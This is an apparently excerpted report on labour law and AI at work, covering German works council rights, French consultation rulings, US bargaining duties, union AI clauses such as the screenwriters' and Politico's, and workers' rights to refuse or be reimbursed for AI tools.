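A medical technology manufacturer in Germany let its employees use ChatGPT at work, but only through private accounts and at their own expense. The works council objected in court and lost, mainly because the accounts were private.

### Private accounts in Hamburg

Co-determination is a German works council's strongest right. On the matters listed in section 87(1) of the Works Constitution Act, an employer may act only with the council's agreement, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. In a case before the Hamburg labour court, a manufacturer had published guidelines for AI use on its intranet, and Fingerle and Schubert (2024) report that using AI was voluntary. The group works council, which represents staff across a corporate group, thought the company had grossly violated its rights and asked the court for an interim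 injunction to make the company block ChatGPT and forbid its use.

The court refused on 16 January 2024. The law blog Employment Law Worldview and *Germany*, a commentary by the employment lawyers Schulke and Papke, explain how it dealt with each provision.

Section 87(1), number 1, covers rules about order and conduct in the workplace. German courts distinguish these from instructions on how to do the job, which an employer can give without the works council's agreement. The Hamburg court regarded ChatGPT as a work tool and the guidelines as instructions about work. An order to use ChatGPT would presumably also count as an instruction about work.

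Number 6 covers technical equipment designed to monitor behaviour or performance. The company had not installed ChatGPT or set up any accounts, so it could not see who used it, when, for how long or for what. Staff had to disclose when AI had helped with a piece of work, but that information came from them, not the software. The company's browser records could show that someone had used ChatGPT, but the two sides already had an agreement on browsers.

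Number 7 covers health protection. The court accepted that AI might conceivably cause mental stress but found no concrete danger. The remaining provision, section 90, expressly mentions AI and gives the council a right to information and consultation before the employer introduces it. But a breach is not grounds for an injunction, so the council could not have used it to stop the company either.

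The employees' elected council had no right to negotiate over the tool because the employees used private accounts, where the employer could not see their prompts. If the company had bought everyone an account, it could have monitored their use but would probably have needed the council's agreement first. An employer that wants to avoid negotiating therefore has a reason to let staff subscribe to their own tools, though it then gives up the usage figures and much of its control over where its documents go.

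### Company accounts in Germany

There still seems to be no German ruling on company AI accounts, but introducing them would probably require a works council's agreement. German courts ask whether equipment can be used to monitor staff, whatever the employer intends. In March 2022 the Federal Labour Court applied this test to Microsoft 365 and held that introducing it across a company required a works council's agreement. A ChatGPT Enterprise workspace would surely meet the same test, because an owner can retrieve time-stamped conversations from it. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, by the large law firm CMS, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot writing the minutes of a meeting, which lets other people trace who said what.

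Employers seem to accept that AI systems regularly require co-determination. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper by the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, says they do because co-determination applies even if monitoring is only theoretically possible. It treats the Hamburg ruling as an exception.

Two other rights depend on what the AI does. According to Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), section 95 may require the council's agreement if an employer uses AI to apply guidelines for choosing whom to make redundant, but it would not normally apply to an assistant that drafts and summarises text. The EU's AI Act also requires employers to inform the works council before using a high-risk AI system.

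Number 6 is about monitoring, so an agreement under it would typically limit who may read the logs and whether managers may use them in performance reviews. Number 6 gives the council no formal say over whether staff must use AI, but the council can ask for further concessions in return for signing. An employer would also struggle to enforce a quota like MedTech's 200 queries a month without counting queries, which number 6 covers.

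### French rulings on consultation

French employee representatives have weaker rights than German ones, yet they have won most of their AI cases. Article L.2312-8 of the Labour Code requires a company with at least 50 employees to consult its social and economic committee, the French equivalent of a works council, before introducing new technologies. The employer doesn't have to follow the committee's opinion. The first-instance rulings in the table come from judges in urgent proceedings, who can quickly stop an obvious breach of the law but don't set binding precedents.

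| Court and date | Tool | Who used it | Consultation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Several applications with AI, in a "pilot phase" | All the staff concerned, at least in part | Yes |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Writing and transcription tools | Staff of trade magazines | Yes |
| Paris, September 2025 | Optional platform for generative AI | 800 people, then all staff | Yes |
| Paris, September 2025 | New version of a chatbot for HR questions | 1,500 people | No |
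| Nanterre, January 2026 | Two programs that record employees' skills | All staff, up from two business units | Yes |
| Paris, February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot | Volunteers, for four months | No |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant | Editorial teams | Yes |

In the first Nanterre case, the company eventually opened a consultation, but staff were already using the tools, which the company said was only an experiment. The labour-law weekly Semaine sociale Lamy (2025) reports that the judge saw the pilot as a first stage of implementation, because all the staff concerned were using the tools in real conditions. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of 1,000 euros a day for breaches, and awarded the committee 5,000 euros. The article suggests that a company could still test several products on a few people before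 choosing one.

The Créteil case involved two subsidiaries of Infopro Digital, a publisher of trade magazines, whose management argued that generative AI was not a new technology. The judge thought its novelty could not seriously be disputed. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, this was the first time a French judge had expressly called AI a new technology under article L.2312-8. The judge also found that tools for polishing, summarising and writing articles were likely to affect how press employees worked.

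The public broadcaster France Télévisions noticed staff visiting AI websites from their work computers, so it built MedIAGen, a platform that gave them secure access to the same kinds of model. The company argued that nobody had to use the platform, but the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) records that the judge still required consultation. In its own documents, the company said the platform would make work more efficient and let staff build their own assistants, and it planned to offer the platform to everyone. The fact that the technology could affect workers was enough to require consultation, even though nobody yet knew how it would affect them.

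In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, the law professor Grégoire Loiseau criticises the judge for relying on a mere suspicion of risk. He thinks a committee should have to identify a foreseeable effect, particularly when 800 people have already used the tool for months. But in that case the employer controlled most of the evidence about those effects and had not consulted the committee before giving the first 800 people access. A strict burden of proof would reward companies for introducing a tool without consulting the committee first.

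The same judge let France Télévisions upgrade its HR chatbot without a new consultation because the committee had already given an opinion on the first version in 2022. The upgrade replaced older language software with a large language model, which the judge treated as an improvement to the existing tool. This approach could leave a large gap in workers' rights, since AI vendors often replace the model behind an assistant, and the new model may be able to do much more of someone's job. To get a new consultation, the committee would have to show that the update added functions likely to affect workers.

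The second Nanterre case shows how a committee can do that. CS Group, a software company, wanted to replace a program in which staff listed their skills and generated CVs. According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the old program already used AI and the new ones didn't do substantially more. But management had told the committee that adoption was "inevitable", and it planned to use the data in annual reviews, which it had not done before. The company claimed in court that staff were free not to use the programs, but the minutes of its meeting suggested they were not. The judge suspended the rollout.

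Less than two weeks later, a Paris judge decided that a company testing Copilot did not have to consult. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation* reports that the judge found the test temporary and voluntary, with a very limited effect on working conditions. The judge added that higher productivity is not in itself a danger to health. But the committee had argued that Copilot was a major change to workingconditions, and had not used the argument that succeeded against France Télévisions, that the tool was a new technology. So the ruling is weak support for the idea that employers can permanently introduce optional assistants without consultation.

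The Paris Court of Appeal took the broadest view, on 21 May 2026. A specialist media company had regulated ChatGPT use through its IT policy and put its own editorial assistant on the intranet. According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), the court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere. The employer could not defend itself by showing that some staff had already used AI on their own initiative, although private use had left the works council without a say in the Hamburg case. The comparison is imperfect, because the French company also supplied its own tool.

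Whether the company had in effect already decided to keep the tool mattered more in these cases than whether staff could decline to use it, and none of the cases was decided on the basis of who owned the tool.

### What a consultation achieves

In *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), published by the journalists' union SNJ-CGT, Infopro Digital's staff representatives say that after they won at Créteil, the company switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and one called Digi, and not until late August. The consultation began in late September. An outside firm spent two months studying the project and concluded that staff lacked information and training. Both committees gave unfavourable opinions. Management rejected their requests for a charter and for regular consultations as the project developed, promised a training plan, and switched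 the two tools back on.

This account comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but the tools' return is unsurprising because a right to consultation does not include a veto. The committees gained a delay of about three months, two expert reports and a training plan that they feared would be too small. The delay may be the most valuable of these, because the prospect of delay gives a company that wants to launch quickly a reason to offer something before a judge gets involved.

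ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reports that a union at RATP, the Paris transport operator, filed a formal alert on 30 September, alleging a failure to consult elected representatives about AI.

### Bargaining duties in the United States

About one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and most of the others have no elected representatives whom an employer must consult. Where private-sector workers do have a union, the National Labor Relations Act requires the employer to bargain in good faith over terms and conditions of employment. The two sides may bargain over whether to make a change (decision bargaining) or over its consequences for workers, such as severance pay or retraining (effects bargaining). Employers almost always have to bargain over effects, but a union has little leverage once the employer has made the decision.

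Whether an employer must bargain over the decision depends largely on its motive. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had to bargain before giving its maintenance work to a contractor, because the same work continued and the aim was to cut labour costs. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), it held that a company could close part of its business without bargaining over that decision. The Court said it was expressing no view on automation.

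Suppose the pump company's translators worked in the United States and had a union. If the company used AI to replace half of them and kept producing the same manuals, the case would look much like *Fibreboard*. If it used AI to launch a new product, such as a live translation service for customers, it could argue that it was changing the direction of its business. Many decisions aim both to cut labour costs and to change the business, and the union can't easily find out which motive mattered. In a 2003 case about cinema projectionists, the layoffs came years after the new projectors, so a federal appeals court inferred that the motive was to cut labour costs.

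Employers may have to bargain over a mandate to use AI even if nobody loses a job to it. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, has required bargaining over drug tests for current employees and over hidden workplace cameras, partly because these could lead to employees losing their jobs. A quota of AI queries enforced by fines seems at least as closely tied to the terms of employment. An employer that only offers an optional assistant has a better argument that nothing important has changed, unless it also uses the assistant's logs to evaluate employees.

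However, the union may already have given up its right to bargain. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause, which reserves certain decisions to the employer. Suppose the translators' contract lets management "introduce new methods and equipment". Under the "contract coverage" standard, which the Board adopted in 2019, the company could argue that this wording covers an AI assistant. In December 2024, in a case about cameras in trucks, the Board returned to its older standard, under which a union gives up its right to bargain only if it does so clearly and unmistakably. Under that standard, such a general clause would probably not waive the right, particularly for monitoring or discipline based on AI logs.

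That protection is not very secure. The Board has changed its standard repeatedly, and President Trump's appointees may change it again. Employers can also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, which prefers the looser standard. The Board doesn't seem to have decided a case on AI layoffs yet, and some unions have withdrawn complaints because they feared a bad precedent.

Even a union that wins its case can't block the tool indefinitely, because an employer that has bargained in good faith can generally impose its final offer once talks reach a genuine deadlock. The French committees got their suspensions from a judge within months, but a dispute before the Board can take years, and by then the company may have rebuilt its work around the AI.

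### Can an employee refuse?

An American employee without a contract that limits the reasons for dismissal usually has no right to refuse to use an AI tool, even if they do better work without it. In every state except Montana, the default is employment at will, which means either side can end the job at any time for almost any reason.

Employees have somewhat more protection if they act together. The National Labor Relations Act covers most private-sector workers even if they have no union, so a petition like the one at Meta is generally protected. In 1962 the Supreme Court protected seven non-union workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. But employees who stay at work, take their full pay and refuse only the AI part of the job would probably lose this protection, because the National Labor Relations Board treats that as a partial strike. Most states also bar employers from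 firing someone for refusing to break the law, which could help a nurse whose manager tells her to paste patients' records into an unapproved chatbot.

Disability law can require an exception. An employer with at least 15 staff must make reasonable accommodations for a qualified employee with a disability unless this would cause undue hardship. If a blind employee's screen reader can't operate the company's AI assistant, the employer might have to fix the problem, provide a different tool or let her work without one. The employer can choose among solutions that work, even if she prefers a different one. It also doesn't have to lower an output target that applies to everyone, so letting her work without AI might not help her much if the target assumes AI use.

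The same law can help people who want to use AI. Some of the blind and low-vision software professionals who secretly used banned tools might have had a claim to use them openly, if no other accommodation worked as well and their employer could manage the security risk.

A 2017 federal appeals court ruling is a close precedent for religious objections to AI tools. Beverly Butcher, a coal miner in West Virginia, refused to use a hand scanner that recorded attendance because he associated it with the Mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation. The company refused to exempt him, although it let two workers with injured hands enter their numbers on a keypad. He retired under protest. A jury found for him, the total award came to nearly $587,000, and the appeals court upheld the result.

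Employers now face a stricter test than the one in Butcher's case. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court held that an employer can refuse a religious accommodation only if it would impose a substantial burden on the business as a whole. Exempting a translator from using AI should place little burden on her employer if she produces accurate pages at the normal speed without it. Someone whose whole job is to supervise AI agents would find it much harder to get an exemption.

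The belief also has to be sincere and religious, or a moral conviction that plays a similar part in the person's life. Worries about job losses or data centres' electricity use would not normally qualify on their own. No court seems to have decided a case about a religious objection to generative AI, so it is uncertain how far Butcher's victory would apply to one.

### Who pays for the tool

A California employer that adopted Hamburg's arrangement, in which staff paid for their own accounts, might have to reimburse them. Section 2802 of the state's Labor Code requires employers to cover necessary expenses that employees incur in doing their jobs, and employees can't waive this right. In *Cochran v. Schwan's Home Service* (2014), a state appeals court held that employers who require employees to use their personal mobile phones for work must pay a reasonable share of the bill, even if the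 work calls cost the employees nothing extra.

An AI subscription raises much the same issue. If a translator needs a $20-a-month subscription for her job and uses it for work 60 percent of the time, $12 a month would be a plausible share for her employer to cover. The hard part is proving that she needs it. Her case is strong if her manager expects AI-assisted output and the company supplies no tool, but weak if the company provides an assistant and she prefers another. Hamburg's staff would have been in between, since using ChatGPT was voluntary but might have become hard to avoid if colleagues who used it worked faster.

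Most American workers don't have this protection. Federal law generally lets an employer make staff pay for their tools as long as the cost doesn't push their pay below the minimum wage or cut into required overtime pay.

California's wage orders, which set working conditions industry by industry, require employers to provide and maintain any tools the job needs. But an employee who earns at least twice the state minimum wage, or $33.80 an hour in 2026, may have to bring the hand tools and equipment customary in the trade, such as a car mechanic's wrenches, much as artisans once supplied their own.

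An employer might one day argue that a personal AI assistant is customary equipment for programmers or translators, and so falls under the exception in the wage orders. The argument looks weak because the commission that wrote the orders read the exception narrowly, to cover hand tools and items such as tool belts but not power tools. The exception also makes more sense for wrenches, which a mechanic keeps, than for a subscription, which a worker only rents.

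### Who owns prompts, settings and output

Paying for an AI tool gives an employee little claim to what she makes with it. US courts decide whether the employer owns a work under the work-for-hire doctrine by asking whether it was the kind of work the employer hired her to do, whether she did it substantially within working time and space, and whether she did it at least partly to serve the employer. Who holds the account is not part of this test, so a private account would not normally make the translator's glossary hers.

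Some of the material produced in AI-assisted work has no copyright. A one-line prompt is probably too short to qualify, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The parts of an AI-assisted translation most likely to have copyright are therefore the ones the translator wrote or reworked herself, and her employer owns the copyright in those parts by default.

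An employer can often control the rest through confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. California's Labor Code goes further by giving the employer everything an employee acquires by virtue of her employment, except her pay. It is unclear how far that covers a clever way of instructing a chatbot, since workers can generally take their ordinary skills with them when they leave.

Who owns an AI tool can affect who owns an invention made with it. Section 2870 of California's Labor Code stops an employer from claiming an invention that an employee developed entirely in her own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. An employee who builds a new translation program at the weekend on a company AI account has probably used the employer's equipment and could lose this protection. A private account would avoid that problem, but the employer could still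 claim the program if it related to the company's business or resulted from her work there.

Under German law, an employer can claim an invention that an employee makes on the job, but must pay the employee reasonable compensation. The right to compensation covers inventions that could qualify for a patent or similar protection, so a translator whose glossary and prompts made the whole department faster would usually get nothing extra under it.

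## Union contracts and the arguments over compulsory AI use

American employees usually have no legal right to refuse to use their company's AI tools, but a union contract can give them one. Hollywood screenwriters have had this right since September 2023, when the Writers Guild of America (WGA) ended its strike against the big studios.

### The screenwriters' clause

The writers worried mostly about money. Studios pay much less for a rewrite than for an original script. According to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), writers feared that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them.

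Article 72 of the 2023 Hollywood writers' agreement covers AI, and *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces it in full. Under Article 72, a company may not require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a generative AI program that produces script material, and ChatGPT is given as an example. The company can still require AI programs that don't write anything, such as a plagiarism checker.

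A writer needs the company's consent to use AI and has to follow its policies on privacy, security and copyright. This applies even if she uses her own ChatGPT subscription. She can also decline to write with AI, even if the studio provides the account. A WGA representative told LAist that every writer he knew loathed AI, but that the union wanted to leave room for uses such as research.

The contract still lets a studio give a writer an AI-produced screenplay to rewrite, but makes this expensive. The studio must tell her that AI produced the script and pay her at least the minimum for an original screenplay, plus the supplement for writers who start with no assigned material. She also counts as the first writer when the studio works out credits. If a second writer later revises her version, the studio can pay that person the lower rewrite rate.

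Suppose a freelance translator charges $1,000 to translate a manual and $600 to correct an AI translation of it. The pump company would normally save $400, minus the cost of the AI, by giving her an AI draft. Under a rule like the screenwriters', it would have to pay her $1,000 either way, and she would keep the time saved. The rule protects her income but gives the company little reason to use AI unless it wants the manual sooner.

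*AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), by LRI Online, a consultancy that advises employers, says the contract's AI article protects studios as much as writers. The consultancy has an interest in playing down what unions achieve, but its claim is reasonable. A studio may be unable to copyright AI-written passages, and the contract lets it reject any use of AI that could put copyright at risk.

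The ban on compulsory use doesn't clearly stop a studio from preferring writers who volunteer to use AI. There seems to be no published arbitration on the ban, so it is hard to know what would happen to a writer who agreed to use AI only because she thought she would otherwise lose the job.

### What the 2026 agreement added

The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) kept the 2023 protections and added one more, which requires a company to notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' scripts for training AI. The union can then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

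The duty to notify applies only if the company receives compensation, the buyer is an unaffiliated third party, and the buyer will train a commercial AI system that is open to the public and creates new material. A studio that trained its own in-house model on the same scripts would not have to tell the union under this clause. The contract also does not entitle writers to any of the licence fee.

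The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the union's summary of the deal "fairly light" on AI. The Writers Guild of America had other priorities, including its health fund. The union says in its guide to the contract that it accepted a four-year term, instead of the previous three, to get the money the fund needed. It projects $321 million in extra contributions. As a result, the AI provisions, mostly written in 2023, will stay in force until May 2030 unless both sides agree to reopen them.

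The union has also joined the legal dispute over training data, signing on to two briefs in October 2026 that support The New York Times in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Know Your Rights*. On the same page, the union advises writers to refuse if a studio asks to use AI to transcribe a pitch meeting, because it considers a transcript free written material, though Article 72 doesn't mention transcription.

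### What other unions have won

Few other unions seem to have won a full right to refuse. More often, their contracts require the employer to tell them about a new tool or discuss it with them. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reports that the NewsGuild, which represents American journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. At ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company, management must notify the union and negotiate before it introduces new AI tools. The contract also says AI should support workers and not replace them.

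Local 891 of the stage and film crew union IATSE represents about 10,000 people in British Columbia and the Yukon. Its contract, described in Phan Nay's *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (2026), defines terms such as "machine learning" and requires consultation before an AI tool goes into use. It also protects workers from liability if an AI tool their employer asks them to use infringes copyright.

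| What the clause grants | Example | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Politico journalists: 60 days before an AI tool that would materially affect their jobs | Introduce the tool after discussing it |
| Consultation | IATSE Local 891: before an AI tool goes into use | Disregard the union's advice |
| Bargaining | Politico and ZeniMax: before certain new AI tools | Hold out for its own terms |
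| Consent | Screen actors: before an AI replica replaces them | Ask a different actor |
| Right to refuse | Screenwriters: AI programs that write scripts | Supply an AI draft and pay the full fee |
| Protection from liability | IATSE Local 891: if a required tool breaks copyright law | Require the tool |
| Limits on data use | Some contracts restrict what tracking software may collect | Collect everything else |
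| Share of gains | Screenwriters: full pay for reworking an AI draft, but no guaranteed share of licence fees | Keep the licence fees |

Under the IATSE clause on liability, an employer may require workers to use AI but is responsible for the consequences. Such a clause is probably easier to win than a right to refuse AI, because an employer that trusts its tool gives up little by agreeing.

Clauses on data and shared gains are the least developed. Journalists have sought limits on the use of their names, likenesses and work, and a right to opt out of AI training, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. As in the two-translator example, an individual opt-out gives workers little bargaining power if their colleagues' records are just as useful.

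### The Politico arbitration

Politico's journalists have shown that an AI clause can be enforced. Their first contract, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing an AI tool that would materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires AI used in newsgathering to follow the newsroom's ethical standards and have human oversight.

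NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes the two Politico products in dispute. One published live AI summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate at the top of the homepage. The other let subscribers generate 500-word reports that cited journalists' articles. No editor checked either product's output before publication, and both produced errors. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had failed to give proper notice, bargain or provide the required oversight.

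The arbitrator also wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That comment is about products from 2024, and AI systems have improved a lot since. The findings on notice and bargaining don't depend on how good the AI is.

NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that Politico agreed in May 2026, after months of further talks, to shut down both products. This was about 21 months after the convention. Both accounts come from the union, but the shutdown is a concrete result, and a much better one than the French publisher's staff got from their consultation.

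Politico had to give notice and bargain, but the clause as the union describes it gives the union no veto. Axios therefore overstates the clause when it says Politico introduced the tools without the union's "permission". The journalists objected to AI that published under Politico's name without their involvement, not to compulsory use, so a personal right to refuse AI would not have addressed their objection.

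### Whether the clauses work, and who has them

We can't tell from one newsroom's win what such clauses do for most workers. The best broader evidence is the Equitable Growth survey, designed by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,634 US union members in January and February 2025 and asked whether their contracts contained any of six protections against electronic monitoring or automated tools that track workers.

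In the survey, 38 percent of respondents reported at least one protection, 42 percent didn't know, and 20 percent reported none. If everyone who gave a definite answer was right, the true share with a protection could be anywhere from 38 to 80 percent. The most common protection was notice of new tools, at 23 percent. The others ranged from 18 percent for an explanation of how the employer will use the data to 12 percent for a right to correct it.

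Older contracts were more likely to contain a protection. Of those negotiated in 2021 or earlier, 51 percent had one, compared with 36 percent of those from 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so many of these clauses must have been written for older technology, such as cameras and location trackers. The survey didn't cover a right to refuse AI.

In the survey, 38 percent of members agreed that they had meaningful input into how technology was used at their job and 34 percent disagreed, but "strongly disagree" was the most common single answer. About a quarter said they understood how tracking tools affected their job but had no such input.

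People who reported contract rights to notice, explanation, access or correction were more likely to say they had input, but this was not true of limits on data collection or rights to dispute decisions. Hertel-Fernandez cautions that this does not prove cause and effect. Members who go to union meetings are more likely both to know what is in their contract and to feel that they have a say. Members whose union had prepared to strike, or had invited them to bargaining sessions, were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a protection, so a strong union might produce both the protections and the input.

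A more convincing study would use the text of the contracts instead of members' memories, and would follow the same workplaces before and after they got an AI clause. The survey is weak evidence that the clauses help, but fairly good evidence that many union members don't know whether they have one.

Most American workers couldn't have such a clause because no union represents them. Axios reports that unions represented 11.2 percent of US workers in 2025, or about 16.5 million people. Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* puts the private-sector figure at about 6 percent. If 38 percent of unionised workers have some protection against automated tracking, they make up roughly 4 percent of the workforce.

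Union coverage is lowest in some of the jobs where people use AI the most. It is 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance, compared with 36 percent in education and libraries. Gallup found the most daily AI use in the technology and finance industries.

### Arguments for a right to refuse

A journalist can lose readers' trust over an AI tool's mistake even if she had no part in choosing it. The Politico union's lawyer, Amos Laor, argued that ethical standards are part of journalists' labour rights because their reputations depend on those standards. An employer can reply that it has always decided how people do their work, and that it usually pays when the work goes wrong. That is a good answer if the employer accepts the blame, as the IATSE clause requires, but not if a manager insists on the tool and then disciplines the worker for its errors.

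Even then, most of the problem would go away if the worker could overrule the tool, as some of the call-centre agents in India could.

The argument about skill is harder to judge. A translator who only corrects AI drafts for five years may get worse at translating. This would hurt her more than her employer, because the company would still have its AI, while she might need the lost skill for her next job. Employers can answer that skills go out of date all the time, and that nobody expects a company to keep its secretaries good at shorthand. But a translator needs at least some of the old skill to notice when the AI is wrong, whereas secretaries never needed shorthand to notice mistakes made with a word processor.

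The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that stronger bargaining rights encourage employers to invest in their workers' skills and discretion. Its case study of one large company, Deutsche Telekom, can show that this is possible, but German labour law and works councils make the company a poor guide to what would happen in an American office.

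A right to refuse AI might not preserve much skill, because most workers with that right would probably still use it on busy days. Paid time to do some of the work without AI would address the loss of skill more directly, and the employer could predict how many hours it would take.

Hertel-Fernandez's earlier survey of 1,273 US workers found that those under more intense automated monitoring reported more anxiety, more injuries and more pressure to work at unsafe speeds. Employers may monitor dangerous, fast-paced jobs more closely, so the monitoring did not necessarily cause these problems. In the German experiment, people required to use ChatGPT felt less overloaded than those who worked without it.

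Any relief from a heavy workload could disappear as soon as the employer raises the target, and refusing AI would then only make the target harder to meet. A union concerned about workload would do better to bargain over targets and staffing than over who has to use AI.

Some people object to AI on principle. Teachers in British Columbia have raised concerns about plagiarism, students' privacy and the environment. The usual reply is that employees don't approve their employer's suppliers, and that a firm could hardly function if they did. This argument is convincing at a company built around AI, but less so where an exception would place very little burden on the employer, as with some religious exemptions.

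Workers want a share of what AI earns or saves. Ramamurti points out that different groups might ask for different things. Some would rather have a four-day week than more pay, and others might accept AI without compensation because it takes over tasks they dislike. These differences favour bargaining rather than a single rule for everyone.

An employer can reply that it paid for the AI and took the risk, and that competition will pass much of the benefit to customers. In the freelance translator's case, there is $400 to divide, less whatever the AI costs. Because of the hold-up problem, a split would suit both sides better than leaving everything to one. A right to refuse would help the translator get her share even if she were happy to use AI, because she could agree to use it in return for part of the saving.

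A right to refuse is useful mainly as something to bargain with. For most of the specific harms, a narrower clause would work better and cost the employer less.

### Employers' reasons for keeping control

Employers reasonably worry about competition. If one newspaper has to give 60 days' notice of every major AI tool and its rival doesn't, the rival can start using the same tools sooner. The NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, answers on commercial grounds. *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught* (Tameez, 2026) quotes him telling publishers not to "lean into the very unpopular thing" and to focus on human storytelling. That might work for a newspaper whose readers care who wrote the article, but it is unlikely to work for pump manuals.

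A better answer is to bind an employer's competitors to the same terms. The screenwriters' agreement covers more than two hundred companies, many of them subsidiaries of the same studios, so no major studio can undercut the others by forcing its writers to use AI. The NewsGuild's contracts each cover one employer or newsroom. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues for bargaining across whole industries, because a high rate of union membership is sometimes not enough by itself. Even an industry-wide contract doesn't bind competitors abroad.

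Of employers' reasons for controlling workers' use of AI, security is the one unions find easiest to accept. The screenwriters' consent rule gives studios full control over which AI tools may be used on their scripts, but studios cannot make writers use those tools.

Employers also want everyone to work in the same way. If half of a hospital's staff kept their notes in an AI system and the other half refused, a nurse starting the night shift would have to look in two places. An individual right to refuse suits screenwriters because a script can be judged on its own, however it was written. It suits shared systems much less well, and a collective decision before the system is introduced makes more sense for them.

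Some people who advise employers agree that staff should be involved. Walton testified to the US House committee that handles labour issues that using data to manage people is nothing new, but urged employers to be fully transparent and involve workers in adopting these tools, since employers who don't "will lose good employees". Employers have reason to fear losing staff who are hard to replace, but the threat of resignation protects other workers much less than a contract does.

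### Refusals to bargain in British Columbia

Canadian employers have cited the speed of change as their reason for keeping AI out of contracts altogether. Crystal Braunwarth, co-chair of the BC Federation of Labour's AI committee, told Phan Nay that employers had been "flat out refusing to bargain AI language". Unions reported such refusals in talks for dockworkers, health-care workers and teachers.

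The British Columbia Institute of Technology (BCIT) is the best-documented case, because both sides gave their account. The union for its 1,800 faculty and staff began talks in October 2025 with three proposals:

- The contract's section on technological change would cover AI, with principles to prevent harm to employees.
- A joint committee would discuss the technology.
- BCIT would disclose any AI surveillance, and a person would review hiring and disciplinary decisions made by AI.

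BCIT's vice-president for people, Chris Hudson, said AI was changing too fast for the two sides to agree on contract language. He also pointed to an AI council made up of the institute's leaders. The union's president, Colin Jones, said the union wasn't persuaded but dropped its proposals because AI was not a top priority in that round of bargaining. The two sides ratified a contract without the proposals in May 2026.

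Hudson's argument is a strange one to make against a committee. If nobody can predict what AI will do next year, it makes sense to agree now on who will meet to discuss it. According to the teachers' union, its employer wouldn't even discuss a committee. The argument is also weak against requiring human review of dismissals, which doesn't depend on which model recommended them. It would be a good argument against a clause listing approved chatbots, because the list would be out of date within months.

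Braunwarth says film crews already have a contract that works. IATSE Local 891's agreement came into effect in 2025 with language that dates from 2023. She says the language still holds up, though it "definitely needs a revamp". The same is true of most contract language after a few years, which supports regular renegotiation more than waiting.

Contract terms on AI also depend on the unions' own priorities, and members may care about AI but care more about pay. The BCIT union gave up its AI proposals to reach a settlement, much as the screenwriters accepted a longer contract to rescue their health fund.

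### The hospital ruling in Ontario

Ontario's public-sector union OPSEU took the question to interest arbitration and lost. In interest arbitration, a board sets the terms of a new contract that the two sides couldn't agree on. The Politico arbitrator, by contrast, was enforcing an existing contract.

Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes a case covering 14,000 allied health and paramedical staff at 57 hospitals, in which OPSEU wanted hospitals to give notice whenever they expected to use AI. On 17 August 2026, a three-member board rejected the proposal because the contract's article on technological change was already broad enough to cover AI.

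The union lost less than it seems, because it can now quote the board if a hospital claims that the existing article doesn't apply to AI. The union's proposal was also very broad, since "whenever" could include a spell-checker. But the existing article helps only if its conditions are met, and an article designed for big new machines might not apply when a vendor adds an AI feature to software the hospital already has.

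The ruling lasts only until the contract expires in March 2027. OPSEU relied on a single clause, but the Canadian Union of Public Employees' 2025 bargaining guide says that no one AI clause can protect workers. It advises local unions to go through the entire contract and add protections over several rounds of bargaining. For example, a ban on contracting out could also stop an employer from giving the work to AI. This approach is slower, but it gives an arbitrator fewer reasons to say that the contract already covers the problem.

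### Proposals to extend bargaining

On 30 November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, published a plan for giving more American workers this kind of bargaining power. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them act on that knowledge. It asks policymakers to strengthen collective bargaining through bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. The Center for American Progress says the bill would raise penalties for union-busting and better protect workers who try to organise their colleagues.

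The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* proposes a wider programme of faster routes to collective bargaining, fewer barriers to workers' having a say over AI, and a ban on the worst uses. The November plan recommends more unions, which is unsurprising because one of its partners is the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation.

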